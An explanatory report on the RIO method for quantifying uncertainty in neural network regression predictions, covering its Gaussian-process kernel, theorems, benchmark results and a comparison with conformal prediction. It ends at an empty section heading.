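# Risto Miikkulainen's RIO method for quantifying uncertainty in neural network predictions

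## The problem RIO addresses

RIO (Residual estimation with an Input/Output kernel) estimates the uncertainty of a trained neural network's predictions. It fits a statistical model to the network's past errors, then uses that model to estimate how far off a new prediction may be and to shift the prediction closer to the likely outcome. Xin Qiu, Elliot Meyerson and Risto Miikkulainen developed RIO at Cognizant, a technology services company, and introduced it in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2019). Miikkulainen is the company's vice president of AI research and a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, according to Cognizant (2026).

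RIO is for regression, which means predicting a number, such as next quarter's revenue. A neural network for regression is a large formula with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the formula's outputs are close to the known outcomes of past cases. The trained network then gives a point prediction for any new input, a single number with no estimate of how far off it may be.

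An invented case shows why that can be too little. A doctor has to choose between two blood pressure drugs, and a network predicts that drug A will lower a patient's pressure by 10 points and drug B by 12. On those numbers the doctor picks B. Now suppose each prediction comes with a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time: 6 to 14 points for A, and a rise of 8 to a fall of 32 for B. If the errors follow a bell curve, B has about one chance in nine of raising the pressure, and A has practically none. For a frail patient the doctor might well give up the 2 points and prescribe A. (Had both ranges been narrow, B would have won with or without them. An interval changes a decision only when it reaches into territory the decision maker cares about.)

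Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen note in *Learning to Estimate Point-Prediction Uncertainty and Correct Output in Neural Networks*, a workshop version of the RIO paper, that a treatment with a good predicted effect may be risky, and that a prediction given without its uncertainty invites too much confidence. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a doctor reading automated eye scans. A 0.1% chance of disease and a 30% chance both come out as "probably healthy", yet the doctor would likely order different follow-up for the two patients.

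### Residuals, Gaussian processes and kernels

A residual is the observed outcome minus the network's prediction. If the network predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 points and it falls by 9, the residual is −3. If the residuals for elderly patients are mostly negative, the network tends to overestimate the fall for that group, and anyone who notices the pattern can lower the predicted fall for the next elderly patient.

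RIO looks for such patterns with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new case by comparing it with known cases, and that gives a variance along with the value. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a miss.) The comparison runs through a kernel, a function that takes two cases and returns a number for how similar they are. One common choice is the radial basis function kernel:

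$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2 l^2}\right)$$

$\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the two cases. The length scale $l$ sets how fast similarity decreases with distance, and $\sigma^2$ is the model's variance before it is fitted to any data.

Suppose there is only one known case, with a value of −3 and no measurement noise, and the model's starting expectation is zero. For a new case one length scale away, the exponential is about 0.61. The model predicts 0.61 × −3, or about −1.8, and the variance drops by 0.61 squared, or 37%. For a new case three length scales away, the exponential is only 0.01, so the prediction is nearly zero and the variance hardly changes. Calculations with thousands of known cases need matrices, but the model behaves the same way. Its variance is small near known cases, and far from them its prediction and variance return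 to their starting values. RIO applies this method to the network's residuals, with a kernel that compares cases by both the network's inputs and its outputs.

### Measuring whether an uncertainty estimate is any good

The RIO papers call the range around a prediction a confidence interval. Statisticians often reserve that term for a range around a fixed unknown, such as an average, and call a range that should contain one future outcome a prediction interval. The doctor needs a prediction interval for one patient's outcome, and Qiu and colleagues mean the same kind when they write that a 95% interval lets a decision maker anticipate possible outcomes "with explicit probability".

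Coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the outcomes for 188 of 200 patients fall inside their 95% intervals, coverage is 94%. Calibration is the agreement between the stated frequency and the actual one, so a model with 94% coverage at the 95% level is close to calibrated at that level. For yes-or-no predictions, Rudner and Toner give the example of a calibrated system that assesses retina images. Of all the images to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten show disease. They also warn that calibration on one set of data does not guarantee calibration on data that differ from it in important ways.

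Good coverage can be nearly worthless. A model could give every patient the same interval, just wide enough to catch 95% of outcomes overall, and the doctor would learn nothing about which patients are hard to predict. So researchers also use scores that reward an interval for being narrow where it can afford to be. The one in the RIO papers is the negative log predictive density, or NLPD. For each test case it takes the probability density that the model gave to the outcome that in fact occurred, takes the logarithm, and flips the sign; the score is the average over all test cases, and lower is better. When the model's prediction is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the outcome is $y$, one case contributes

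$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

If a prediction misses by 3 points, it contributes 5.4 to NLPD when the stated standard deviation is 1, which is far too small, and 4.3 when it is 30, which is far too large. A standard deviation of 3, which matches the miss, gives 2.5. NLPD also improves when the point prediction gets closer, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better intervals. Because NLPD depends on the units of the outcome, it can rank methods on one dataset but can't show whether a method did better on house prices than on wine.

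The RIO papers' use of "calibrate" can be confusing. Qiu and colleagues' workshop paper sets out to "calibrate the point predictions of the NN (i.e. make them more accurate)", which differs from calibration in the statistical sense. A method could move every prediction closer to the truth and still produce 95% intervals that contain only 60% of outcomes, or it could produce perfect intervals without changing the predictions. This report calls the shift that RIO makes to a prediction a correction and uses "calibration" only in the statistical sense.

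### What was on offer in 2019

Researchers had been working on uncertainty in neural networks for decades before RIO, and a practitioner in 2019 had several methods to choose from.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight, normally one number, with a probability distribution. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights from those distributions, runs the network with each set, and measures the uncertainty by the spread of the answers. Finding the right distributions is hard. Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, explain that the distributions cannot be calculated exactly, because a network has too many weights and its mathematical form does not suit exact integration. Their approximation, Bayes by Backprop, learns a distribution for each weight by a variant of ordinary training. That distribution is usually a bell curve with its own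 mean and spread, which doubles the number of parameters. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024), a survey of such methods for engineers, notes that the doubling adds little to what the network can represent, and that people normally apply the technique only to fully connected layers, which rules out many of the more elaborate designs. Exact Bayesian inference would guarantee an accurate account of the model's uncertainty, but Rudner and Toner point out that an approximation loses this guarantee.

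Monte Carlo dropout is much less demanding. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the random switching on at prediction time. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off on each pass, and takes the average output as the prediction and the variance as the measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani's theory treats this as an approximation to a Bayesian model, and they reported no loss of accuracy. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the unchanged training procedure as an advantage.

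Qiu and colleagues' remaining objection to Monte Carlo dropout is fairly narrow. They object that it works only on networks trained with dropout and changes how those networks compute their predictions. Later work gives stronger reasons for caution. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) cites findings that the estimates depend heavily on the dropout settings and compare badly with true Bayesian results. It also cites doubts about whether the method is Bayesian.

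An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The more their predictions disagree, the higher the estimated uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) combined ensembles with two other techniques. Each network outputs a distribution instead of a single number, and training includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to raise the network's error. An ensemble requires training several networks instead of one. Rudner and Toner regard ensembles as a popular method that often works well in practice, but they add that the members can all give the same wrong answer, which creates a false impression of confidence.

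The remaining option was to drop the neural network and use a Gaussian process alone. A Gaussian process provides a variance with each prediction, but an exact one needs a table of the similarity between every pair of training cases. For the largest dataset in the RIO tests, which has 515,345 cases, the full table would have about 266 billion entries and fill about 2 terabytes. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of cases. Sparse approximations avoid these problems by using a small set of representative points in place of the full data. Qiu and colleagues also objected that Gaussian processes tend to predict less well than neural networks.

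Miikkulainen and his coauthors write in the abstract of the main RIO paper that existing methods combining Bayesian models with neural networks are hard to implement, take more computation to train and are usually less accurate than standard networks. That seems a fair description of Bayesian neural networks, but it would be a poor description of ensembles, which often predict better than a single network.

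### The case for an add-on

The stronger part of their case is practical. Most of the networks that companies use are standard ones, and adopting a method that requires a new architecture or training procedure would mean replacing a network that already works. In the workflow that Qiu and colleagues describe, a data scientist builds and trains a network in whatever way suits the problem, then applies RIO as a "meta-step". RIO needs the inputs, the network's outputs and the true outcomes for the training cases, but it doesn't use or change anything inside the network, including its weights. The user therefore still needs data with known outcomes, which someone who bought the network may not have. The US patent application *Quantifying the Predictive Uncertainty of Neural Networks Via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Miikkulainen and Meyerson, 2020) extends its claims to regression models in general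 and names random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Conformal prediction, which is older than RIO, can also estimate the uncertainty of a trained network's predictions without changing the network. In its simplest form, the user sets aside some cases with known outcomes, measures the network's errors on them, and puts an interval around each new prediction wide enough to have covered 95% of those errors. As Rudner and Toner explain, coverage is mathematically guaranteed as long as new data come from the same source as the old, an assumption that often fails in practice. Unlike RIO, this simple form gives every prediction an interval of the same width and does not correct the prediction. The patent application's background section cites twelve earlier works but does not include conformal prediction among them. The method's existence weakens the suggestion that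 anyone who wanted uncertainty estimates in 2019 had to rebuild the network.

### Publication and patents

A provisional US patent application for RIO dates from May 23, 2019, and Qiu and colleagues first posted their paper as a preprint on arXiv on June 3. They presented a short version that year at a workshop on meta-learning (methods that learn about other learning methods) at NeurIPS in Vancouver, and published the full paper at ICLR in 2020. Both are leading machine learning conferences. The source code is public in Cognizant's *Code and supporting materials for the ICLR 2020 RIO paper* (2020), and the datasets come from a public repository, so outsiders can rerun the experiments.

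Cognizant filed the full US application in May 2020, and the US patent office published it on November 26 that year. The US office granted the patent on June 20, 2023, according to the European Patent Office's record *Quantifying the Predictive Uncertainty of Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2022), which also lists European, Canadian and international counterparts.

The European Patent Office's 2023 search report under the same title cites a similar method from July 2017. Tomoharu Iwata and Zoubin Ghahramani used a neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process, so the Gaussian process in effect models the network's residuals. They trained the two together, whereas RIO leaves an already trained network unchanged and also uses its output in the kernel.

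## How RIO works and what its theorems prove

RIO starts with a trained network and a set of training cases. Each case $i$ has an input $x_i$, an observed outcome $y_i$ and the network's prediction $\hat{y}_i$. RIO computes the residuals, $r_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$, and then fits a Gaussian process (GP) to them.

### The I/O kernel

RIO's kernel is the sum of two radial basis functions, one for the inputs of two cases and one for the network's outputs for them:

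$$k_c = \sigma_{in}^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2 l_{in}^2}\right) + \sigma_{out}^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{y} - \hat{y}')^2}{2 l_{out}^2}\right)$$

The input half can pick up a pattern such as the overestimates for elderly patients, and the output half can pick up errors that vary with the size of the prediction. For example, a network may underestimate a drug's effect whenever it predicts a large one, even for patients who have little else in common. The output also helps when inputs are hard to compare. One dataset in the RIO tests describes each slice of a CT scan with 384 features, and with that many, the distance between two inputs may not help much in predicting whether the network makes similar errors on them. Qiu and colleagues argue that the I/O kernel improves predictions even when distance between inputs carries no useful information.

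Estimating a network's error from both its input and its output long predates RIO. Kim and Bartlett (1995), in *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems*, trained a second neural network to predict the first network's error from that network's input features and output. They used the estimates to put confidence intervals on the first network's outputs, and tested the method on a simple nonlinear function and on fault diagnosis in nuclear power plants. RIO replaces the second network with a GP, which gives a variance along with its error estimate.

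### Fitting the GP and using it

The GP has five adjustable numbers, or hyperparameters: the two signal variances $\sigma_{in}^2$ and $\sigma_{out}^2$, the two length scales $l_{in}$ and $l_{out}$, and a noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ for the part of the residuals that follows no pattern the kernel can express. RIO chooses them by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the GP assigns to the residuals that in fact occurred. With $K_c$ for the table of similarities between all pairs of training cases, $r$ for the list of residuals and $n$ for the number of cases, its logarithm is

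$$\log p(r) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top (K_c + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \lvert K_c + \sigma_n^2 I \rvert - \tfrac{n}{2} \log 2\pi$$

The first term is a penalty for settings that make the actual residuals improbable. Larger variances would reduce that penalty, but the second term makes them costly. If one half of the kernel is of little use, the optimizer usually gives it a small signal variance. (In their workshop paper, Qiu and colleagues print the first term without its inverse, apparently by mistake.)

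For a new case with input $x_*$ and network output $\hat{y}_*$, let $k_*$ be the list of its similarities to the training cases. The GP's estimate of the residual has the mean and variance

$$\bar{r}_* = k_*^\top (K_c + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} r$$

$$\mathrm{var}(r_*) = \sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2 - k_*^\top (K_c + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

RIO's corrected prediction is $\hat{y}_* + \bar{r}_*$. The correction $\bar{r}_*$ is a weighted sum of past residuals, with weights that depend on how similar the new case is to each known one. The variance starts at the sum of the two signal variances and falls as the new case gets closer to known ones.

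The computing time of an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of cases, $O(n^3)$, so RIO uses a sparse approximation, the stochastic variational Gaussian process (SVGP), which learns where to place its $m$ representative points. This reduces time to $O(nm^2)$ and memory from $O(n^2)$ to $O(nm)$. Qiu and colleagues used 50 points in all their experiments, on datasets ranging from a few hundred yacht measurements to half a million cases. With 50,000 training cases, using 50 points cuts the computation by a factor of about a million. So few points may well have smoothed over some detail in the largest dataset.

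### A worked example

Suppose the network predicted 10 and 12 for two training cases with inputs 0 and 1. The residuals were 1.0 and 0.6, so both predictions were too low. The fitted signal variances are both 0.5, the length scales are 1 for inputs and 2 for outputs, and the noise variance is 0.25.

A new case has input 0.5, and the network predicts 11. The case lies half a length scale from each known case in both input and output, so each half of the kernel gives 0.5 × exp(−0.125), or 0.441, and the similarity is 0.882. The two known cases are a full length scale apart in both input and output, so their similarity to each other is 0.607. Solving the equations gives each residual a weight of 0.882 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.607), or 0.475. The correction is 0.475 × (1.0 + 0.6) = 0.76, so RIO reports 11.76. The correction is slightly smaller than the average residual of 0.8 because the GP's noise term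 reduces the weight on each residual.

The variance formula gives 1 − 2 × 0.882 × 0.475, or about 0.16. This variance covers only the systematic part of the residual, and an observed outcome also contains noise. Adding the noise variance gives 0.41, which means a standard deviation of 0.64 and a 95% interval from about 10.5 to 13.0. Without the noise variance, the interval would run from 11.0 to 12.5 and would contain only about 78% of outcomes, even if the rest of the model were right.

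The variance formula in the workshop paper, Equation 6, omits this last step of adding the noise variance, and Qiu and colleagues repeat it in that form in claim 5 of their patent application. Their experiments evidently did include the noise. For a dataset on power plant output, they report an RMSE of 4.05, a learned noise variance of 16.30 and an NLPD of 2.818. Putting the first two numbers into the NLPD formula, with noise as the only source of variance, also gives 2.818. If they had left out the noise, and the remaining variance had been a tenth of the noise variance, the NLPD would have been about 6.2. Cognizant's released code is meant to reproduce the main paper's results, so it presumably adds the noise too, but someone who programs RIO from the printed formulas has to know to add it.

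### Adversarial inputs and the cap on the variance

In the main RIO paper, Miikkulainen and his coauthors also claim that the method is robust to adversarial inputs. The I/O kernel offers some protection. If an attacker changes the input only slightly but the output changes a lot, no known case is similar under the output half of the kernel, and the variance goes up.

Suppose that in the example an attacker gets the network to predict 30 instead of 11 while the input stays almost exactly 0.5. Only the input half of the kernel now contributes to the similarities, which fall to 0.441. The correction halves to 0.38, and RIO's output becomes 30.38, plus or minus 2.0. If the true outcome is still near 11.8, it lies more than 16 points below the bottom of that interval. The variance rises from 0.41 to 1.04, so a hospital that sent every case with a variance above 1.0 to a doctor would catch this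 one. But RIO can't repair the prediction itself, because a correction built from residuals of about 1 point is far too small to remove an error of 18.

The table adds three other cases, worked out from the same two training cases and with noise included.

| New case | Input | Network's output | RIO's prediction | 95% interval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 11 | 11.76 | ±1.3 | 0.41 |
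| Small attack | 0.5 | 14 | 14.47 | ±1.7 | 0.78 |
| Large attack | 0.5 | 30 | 30.38 | ±2.0 | 1.04 |
| Unfamiliar input, no attack | 20 | 11 | 11.38 | ±2.0 | 1.04 |
| Unfamiliar input and output | 20 | 50 | 50.00 | ±2.2 | 1.25 |

The small attack's variance stays under the threshold of 1.0, although its interval misses an outcome of 11.8. The unfamiliar case without an attack has the same variance as the large attack. "Robust" therefore seems too strong a word, because the variance can flag unusual cases, some of which will be attacks, but may miss an attacker who settles for a smaller error.

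The last row of the table shows the most uncertainty RIO can report in this example. The variance formula starts with the sum of the two signal variances and only subtracts from it, so with noise added the total can't exceed $\sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2 + \sigma_n^2$, which is 1.25 here. RIO learns all three variances from past residuals, so those residuals limit how wide the interval can be, however unusual a new case is.

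The network's error has no such limit. The networks in the RIO tests use ReLU units, which make a network's output piecewise linear, and beyond the last boundary the outermost piece continues in a straight line forever. In the example, a network that keeps rising by 2 points per unit of input predicts 50 at input 20. If the true outcome levels off at 13, RIO's interval of 47.8 to 52.2 is far too high. The interval would be just as narrow at input 200.

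Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) designed a GP without this cap in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They also add the GP to a trained network, in their case a Bayesian classifier. Their kernel is close to zero around the training data and grows with the cube of the distance from it. Far enough away, the variance overwhelms the network's output, and the classifier gives every class the same probability. Unlike RIO, the added GP doesn't correct the network's errors, because it leaves the average output unchanged. A RIO user could in principle add such a kernel to RIO's two kernels, but the training data would provide little evidence of how fast it should grow, because it is nearly zero there.

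### The three theorems

Theorems 5.1 to 5.3 in the main RIO paper are meant to explain why it helps to fit the residuals and to include the network's output in the kernel. Qiu and colleagues prove earlier versions of all three in the appendix to their workshop paper.

Theorem 5.1 states that the network and the GP together predict better than either does alone. It assumes that outcomes have the form

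$$y_i = f(x_i) + g(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f$ is a function that a GP can learn, $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, and $g$ is real structure, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, that the GP cannot distinguish from noise. The network has learned some of $g$, so the variance of what remains is $\sigma_g^2 - \delta$ for some positive $\delta$. What remains of $f$ is a function of the same kind as before, with its variance multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ no greater than 1. The GP also has the best possible hyperparameters. Under these assumptions the expected squared errors satisfy

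$$E_{GP+NN} < E_{GP} - \delta \quad \text{and} \quad E_{GP+NN} < E_{NN}$$

The proof writes out all three errors and compares them. The one for the combination is

$$E_{GP+NN} = \mathrm{tr}\left[\left(\alpha^{-1}\Lambda^{-1} + (\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2 - \delta)^{-1}\Phi\Phi^\top\right)^{-1}\right] + \sigma_g^2 - \delta$$

$\Lambda$ contains the variances of the basic patterns that make up the kernel, and $\Phi$ contains the values of those patterns at the training inputs. The trace (tr) is the GP's remaining error on $f$, and the rest is the part of $g$ that neither model has learned.

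The formula is easier to follow when $f$ is a single unknown offset. In this example, $f$ and $g$ each have a variance of 4, the noise has a variance of 1, there are ten training cases, and the network has removed half the variance of both $f$ and $g$. The expected error is 1/(1/4 + 10/5) + 4, or 4.44, for the GP alone; 2 + 2, or 4, for the network alone; and 1/(1/2 + 10/3) + 2, or 2.26, for the combination. By learning half of $g$, the network directly reduces the GP's error by 2. It also leaves the GP with less apparent noise and less of $f$ to learn, so the gain over the GP alone is greater than $\delta$.

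These assumptions exclude most of the ways RIO could fail. A network that has learned nothing true about $g$ has no positive $\delta$, and one that adds errors of a new kind doesn't leave a scaled-down $f$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the network has already learned everything the GP could, and the second inequality becomes an equality. The result is also an average over possible datasets, so the correction can still make predictions worse on a particular one. Qiu and colleagues say their conclusions carry over to SVGP because it is "simply an approximation" of a full GP, but the proofs cover only the full GP.

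By Theorem 5.2, the GP's variance rises with the variance of the network's residuals. Worse residuals mean a larger $\alpha$ or a smaller $\delta$, and either increases the trace, which is also the GP's expected variance. In the example, a worse network that leaves 90% of the variance of $f$ and removes only 0.5 from the variance of $g$ raises the trace from 0.26 to 0.40. So RIO's uncertainty estimates should be higher for a bad network than for a good one. The theorem doesn't cover the comparison a doctor needs, between two patients with the same network, or show that 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

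According to Theorem 5.3, the I/O kernel gives a lower expected error than the input kernel or the output kernel alone. The proof assumes that the data are the sum of a function drawn from the input kernel, a function drawn from the output kernel, and noise. A GP with only the input kernel treats the whole second function as noise, so all of that function's variance adds to its error. A GP with both kernels learns part of the second function. The same reasoning applies to a GP with only the output kernel, which treats the first function as noise.

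This assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion, because if the outcomes are a sum of two such functions, a model of the same sum will do better than a model of one of them. Whether the residuals of real networks have that form has to be tested empirically. Qiu and colleagues go further and write that the I/O kernel is "never worse" than the input kernel alone, because the optimizer can shrink whichever half of the I/O kernel doesn't help. That holds if the optimizer finds the best hyperparameters. With limited data, it may fit the two additional hyperparameters to noise, and in their own tests the input kernel alone did slightly better on both wine datasets.

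### Overfitting and uneven noise

Miikkulainen and his coauthors acknowledge in the main paper that a large network can memorize its training cases until its training error is zero, which makes all the residuals zero and leaves the GP nothing to learn. RIO would then leave the network's predictions uncorrected and report almost no uncertainty, even though the network may predict new cases badly, because the marginal likelihood of a list of zeros keeps rising as the variances shrink. In the experiments, Qiu and colleagues guarded against extreme overfitting by stopping training when the error on a set of validation cases had not improved for 10 passes through the data. A company that applies RIO to an older network may not know whether the network's developers did the same.

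A milder form of the problem is probably common. Networks usually fit their training cases somewhat better than new ones, so training residuals can understate the errors on new cases. If the typical error is 2 points in training and 3 points afterwards, an interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes contains about 81%. This seems to have happened in the workshop results for red wine quality. Qiu and colleagues report a learned noise variance of 0.28, but the RMSE on test cases was 0.672, which is an average squared error of 0.45. A constant variance of 0.45 would have given an NLPD of about 1.02, better than RIO's 1.09. Users can avoid the problem by computing the residuals on cases that the network has not trained on, though this leaves fewer cases for training.

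RIO also learns a single noise variance for all cases. Suppose a drug's effect has a standard deviation of 2 points among young patients and 10 among old ones, with equal numbers of each. The pooled standard deviation is 7.2, so everyone gets an interval of about ±14. That is more than three times as wide as young patients need, and it contains only 84% of outcomes for old patients. More data would not help, because the kernel part of the variance shrinks as known cases accumulate, leaving the noise, which is the same for everyone. On the power plant data, where noise alone accounts for the NLPD to three decimal places, RIO's intervals must have been nearly the same width for every case.

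## What the controlled tests found

In *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, Miikkulainen and his coauthors tested RIO on 12 public regression datasets, with outcomes such as the drag on a yacht's hull, the strength of concrete and the year a song came out. In each run, they set aside a random 20% of the cases for testing, trained a network on the rest and fitted RIO to it. They did 100 runs per dataset with different splits, except for the song-year data, which comes with a fixed split, so they ran it only 10 times. Most of the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

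The tests compared nine methods: the network alone, RIO, four reduced versions of RIO, and three competing methods that provide their own uncertainty estimates. SVGP is the sparse Gaussian process without the network. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) has a kernel that imitates a very wide neural network. The attentive neural process (ANP) is a network that uses a set of known cases to predict a distribution for a new one.

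RIO had a lower RMSE than the original network on all 12 datasets. It was the best method, or statistically tied for best, on 10 of them by RMSE and on 8 by NLPD. The table gives average RMSEs for eight datasets, each in its own units.

| Dataset | Cases | Network alone | RIO | RIO with input kernel only | SVGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts | 308 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 2.03 | 4.42 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 6.23 | 5.97 | 6.01 | 6.87 |
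| Airfoil noise | 1,505 | 4.82 | 3.07 | 3.16 | 3.59 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.691 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| White wine | 4,898 | 0.721 | 0.704 | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4.96 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 4.36 |
| Proteins | 45,730 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| CT scans | 53,500 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 52.07 |

The improvements over the network range from 2% for white wine to 37% for yachts. Some of the larger improvements are probably partly due to weak networks. On the power plant data, an uncorrected random forest had an error of 4.21 and SVGP 4.36, both well below the network's 4.96, so RIO had a lot of room to improve on the network. When Qiu and colleagues applied RIO to the random forest instead, the error fell by only 5%, compared with 18% for the network. A company with a well-tuned network should probably expect a smaller gain.

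RIO also made some individual predictions worse. On seven datasets, it moved more than half of the test predictions closer to the truth in every run, and in some runs on the yacht and CT data it improved more than 80% of them.

Fitting RIO took about 7 seconds for the yachts and 33 minutes for the songs.

### Which parts of RIO matter

Some of the reduced versions use only the input kernel or only the output kernel. In others, the Gaussian process predicts the outcome directly instead of the network's residual.

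On the yacht data, SVGP had an RMSE of 4.42. Adding the network's output to its kernel reduced that to 1.58, and fitting residuals as well reduced it to 1.46, so most of the gain over a plain Gaussian process came from the kernel. The output part of the kernel also helped on the CT data. With the input part alone, the model found no pattern in the 384 features and left the network's error at 1.17, while the full kernel cut it to 0.88.

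Fitting residuals seems to matter more for reliability. When a Gaussian process finds no pattern, its prediction returns to zero. This leaves the network's prediction unchanged if the process is fitting residuals, but can give an absurd answer if it is fitting outcomes directly. In one variant of the song-year test, predicting outcomes directly gave an average RMSE of 208.8, against 9.79 for RIO. That average is consistent with nine ordinary runs and one in which the model dated every song to around the year zero.

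SVGP's error of 52 on the CT data has the same cause. It predicted a location near zero for every slice. Locations in this dataset are never negative, so always predicting the average location would have done better. Subtracting that average before fitting SVGP would have closed part of the gap between 52 and 0.88, so only part of that gap is due to the neural network.

### Where RIO lost

The input kernel did better than the I/O kernel on the two wine datasets, which contradicts the claim that the I/O kernel is "never worse". The differences in RMSE are tiny, at 0.003 and 0.005 on a quality scale from 0 to 10. The paper marks them as statistically significant, but its tests treat the 100 runs as independent even though all of them reuse the same cases, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. RIO's narrow wins are also less certain than they look for this reason.

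SVGP's poor result on the yacht data depended on a kernel setting. The standard kernel has one length scale for all input features. A common refinement gives each feature its own, so that the Gaussian process can ignore features that don't matter. With that change, SVGP's RMSE on the yacht data fell from 4.42 to 0.91, while RIO's fell only to 1.22. RIO was still best or tied for best on 9 of the 12 datasets by both measures, but the main tests understated how well a Gaussian process can perform without a network.

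The NNGP comparison is not very informative either. The NNGP implementation did not estimate noise, and Qiu and colleagues fixed the noise variance at 0.01. Its NLPDs were above 30 on all four datasets where they ran it, while RIO's were below 3. They also ran ANP on those four datasets. It had the best NLPD on the yacht dataset (1.79 against RIO's 2.04) despite an RMSE of 7.59, because it predicted high variances where its errors were large.

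The tests' most serious gap is the absence of deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, two of the most practical alternatives in 2019. The results support the claim that RIO improves a network and usually beats a basic Gaussian process, but they don't show that its uncertainty estimates were better than those from an ensemble of five networks.

### Age estimation and random forests

In a larger test, Qiu and colleagues applied RIO to a network that other researchers had trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, using a dataset of about 172,000 images. RIO reduced the network's average error from 7.43 to 6.35 years. The 95% intervals covered 94% of the true ages, the 90% intervals covered 91%, and the 68% intervals covered 75%. The 68% intervals were therefore too wide. This happens when most errors are small and a few are very large, because a bell curve fitted to all of them is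 too wide in the middle.

In this test, the input kernel compared internal features from the network's first stage, because comparing photographs pixel by pixel would have been of little use. The paper presents RIO's need for only a network's inputs and outputs as an advantage, but someone who can use an image network only through an online service would have to get suitable features elsewhere.

RIO also improved random forests on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was red wine, where it raised the RMSE from 0.625 to 0.642. On the yacht dataset, it cut the RMSE from 1.95 to 0.80. This was the paper's lowest error on that dataset, and it involved no neural network.

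### The dispute over coverage

Qiu and colleagues plotted coverage for all 12 datasets and judged RIO's reasonable in most cases. They discourage using coverage to compare methods, because a method that learns only the overall spread of outcomes can still score well. On the CT data, for example, SVGP's 95% and 90% intervals had acceptable coverage even though its predictions were useless.

In the age test, SVGP's average error was 36 years. Its published scores are consistent with a model that predicts an age of about zero for everyone, with a standard deviation of 38 years. Its 95% interval would then run from −75 to 75 years, and it covered the true ages of 99% of the people in the photographs.

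Coverage alone can't rank methods, so interval widths should be reported with it, but the paper gives none. SVGP's intervals for age would have been about 150 years wide. RIO's NLPD suggests a width of around 35 years, which is far better but still too wide to be much help in predicting a person's age.

People who use an interval rely on its coverage, which they can't determine from NLPD. On red wine, RIO's noise estimate was too low. If errors follow a bell curve and noise makes up nearly all of the variance, its 95% intervals contained only about 88% of outcomes. They would therefore miss about 12% of the time, more than twice the expected 5%, and a user couldn't detect this from the NLPD of 1.09.

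### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gets the width of its intervals from the network's errors on cases set aside from training. Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, give the exact rule. With the sizes of $n$ such errors sorted from smallest to largest, and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width of every interval is the error at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

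With 199 cases and a target of 95%, the half-width of the interval is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 7 points, every new prediction gets an interval of ±7 points.

This works because a new case from the same source is no different from the ones set aside. Its error is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 positions among the 199 old errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 190th is at least 190 in 200. In general,

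$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains the outcome}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit assumes that no two errors are exactly equal. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds however accurate the model is. Verbeke and colleagues also give an example in which a random forest predicts a category, the type of forest cover, from map data. They set aside 1,600 cases and aimed for sets of possible answers that would contain the right one 80% of the time. On 2,000 test cases, the sets contained it 80.35% of the time.

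The guarantee holds only on average. For the drug whose effect has a standard deviation of 2 points among young patients and 10 among old ones, simple conformal prediction would give every patient an interval of about ±16 points. That interval would contain nearly all of the young patients' outcomes but only 90% of the old patients', for an average of 95%. If the new patients come from a different population, even the average coverage may not be 95%.

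A user could combine the two methods by dividing each set-aside error by RIO's standard deviation for that case before sorting. If the 190th smallest ratio is 2.4, each interval should extend 2.4 of RIO's standard deviations to either side, instead of the usual 1.96. The intervals' widths still vary from case to case with RIO's estimates, and the intervals also have the coverage guarantee. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) uses conformal procedures in this way to calibrate the uncertainty of Gaussian processes. For a RIO user, this requires a few hundred cases with known outcomes that are not used to train either the network or RIO.

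### RED and semantic density

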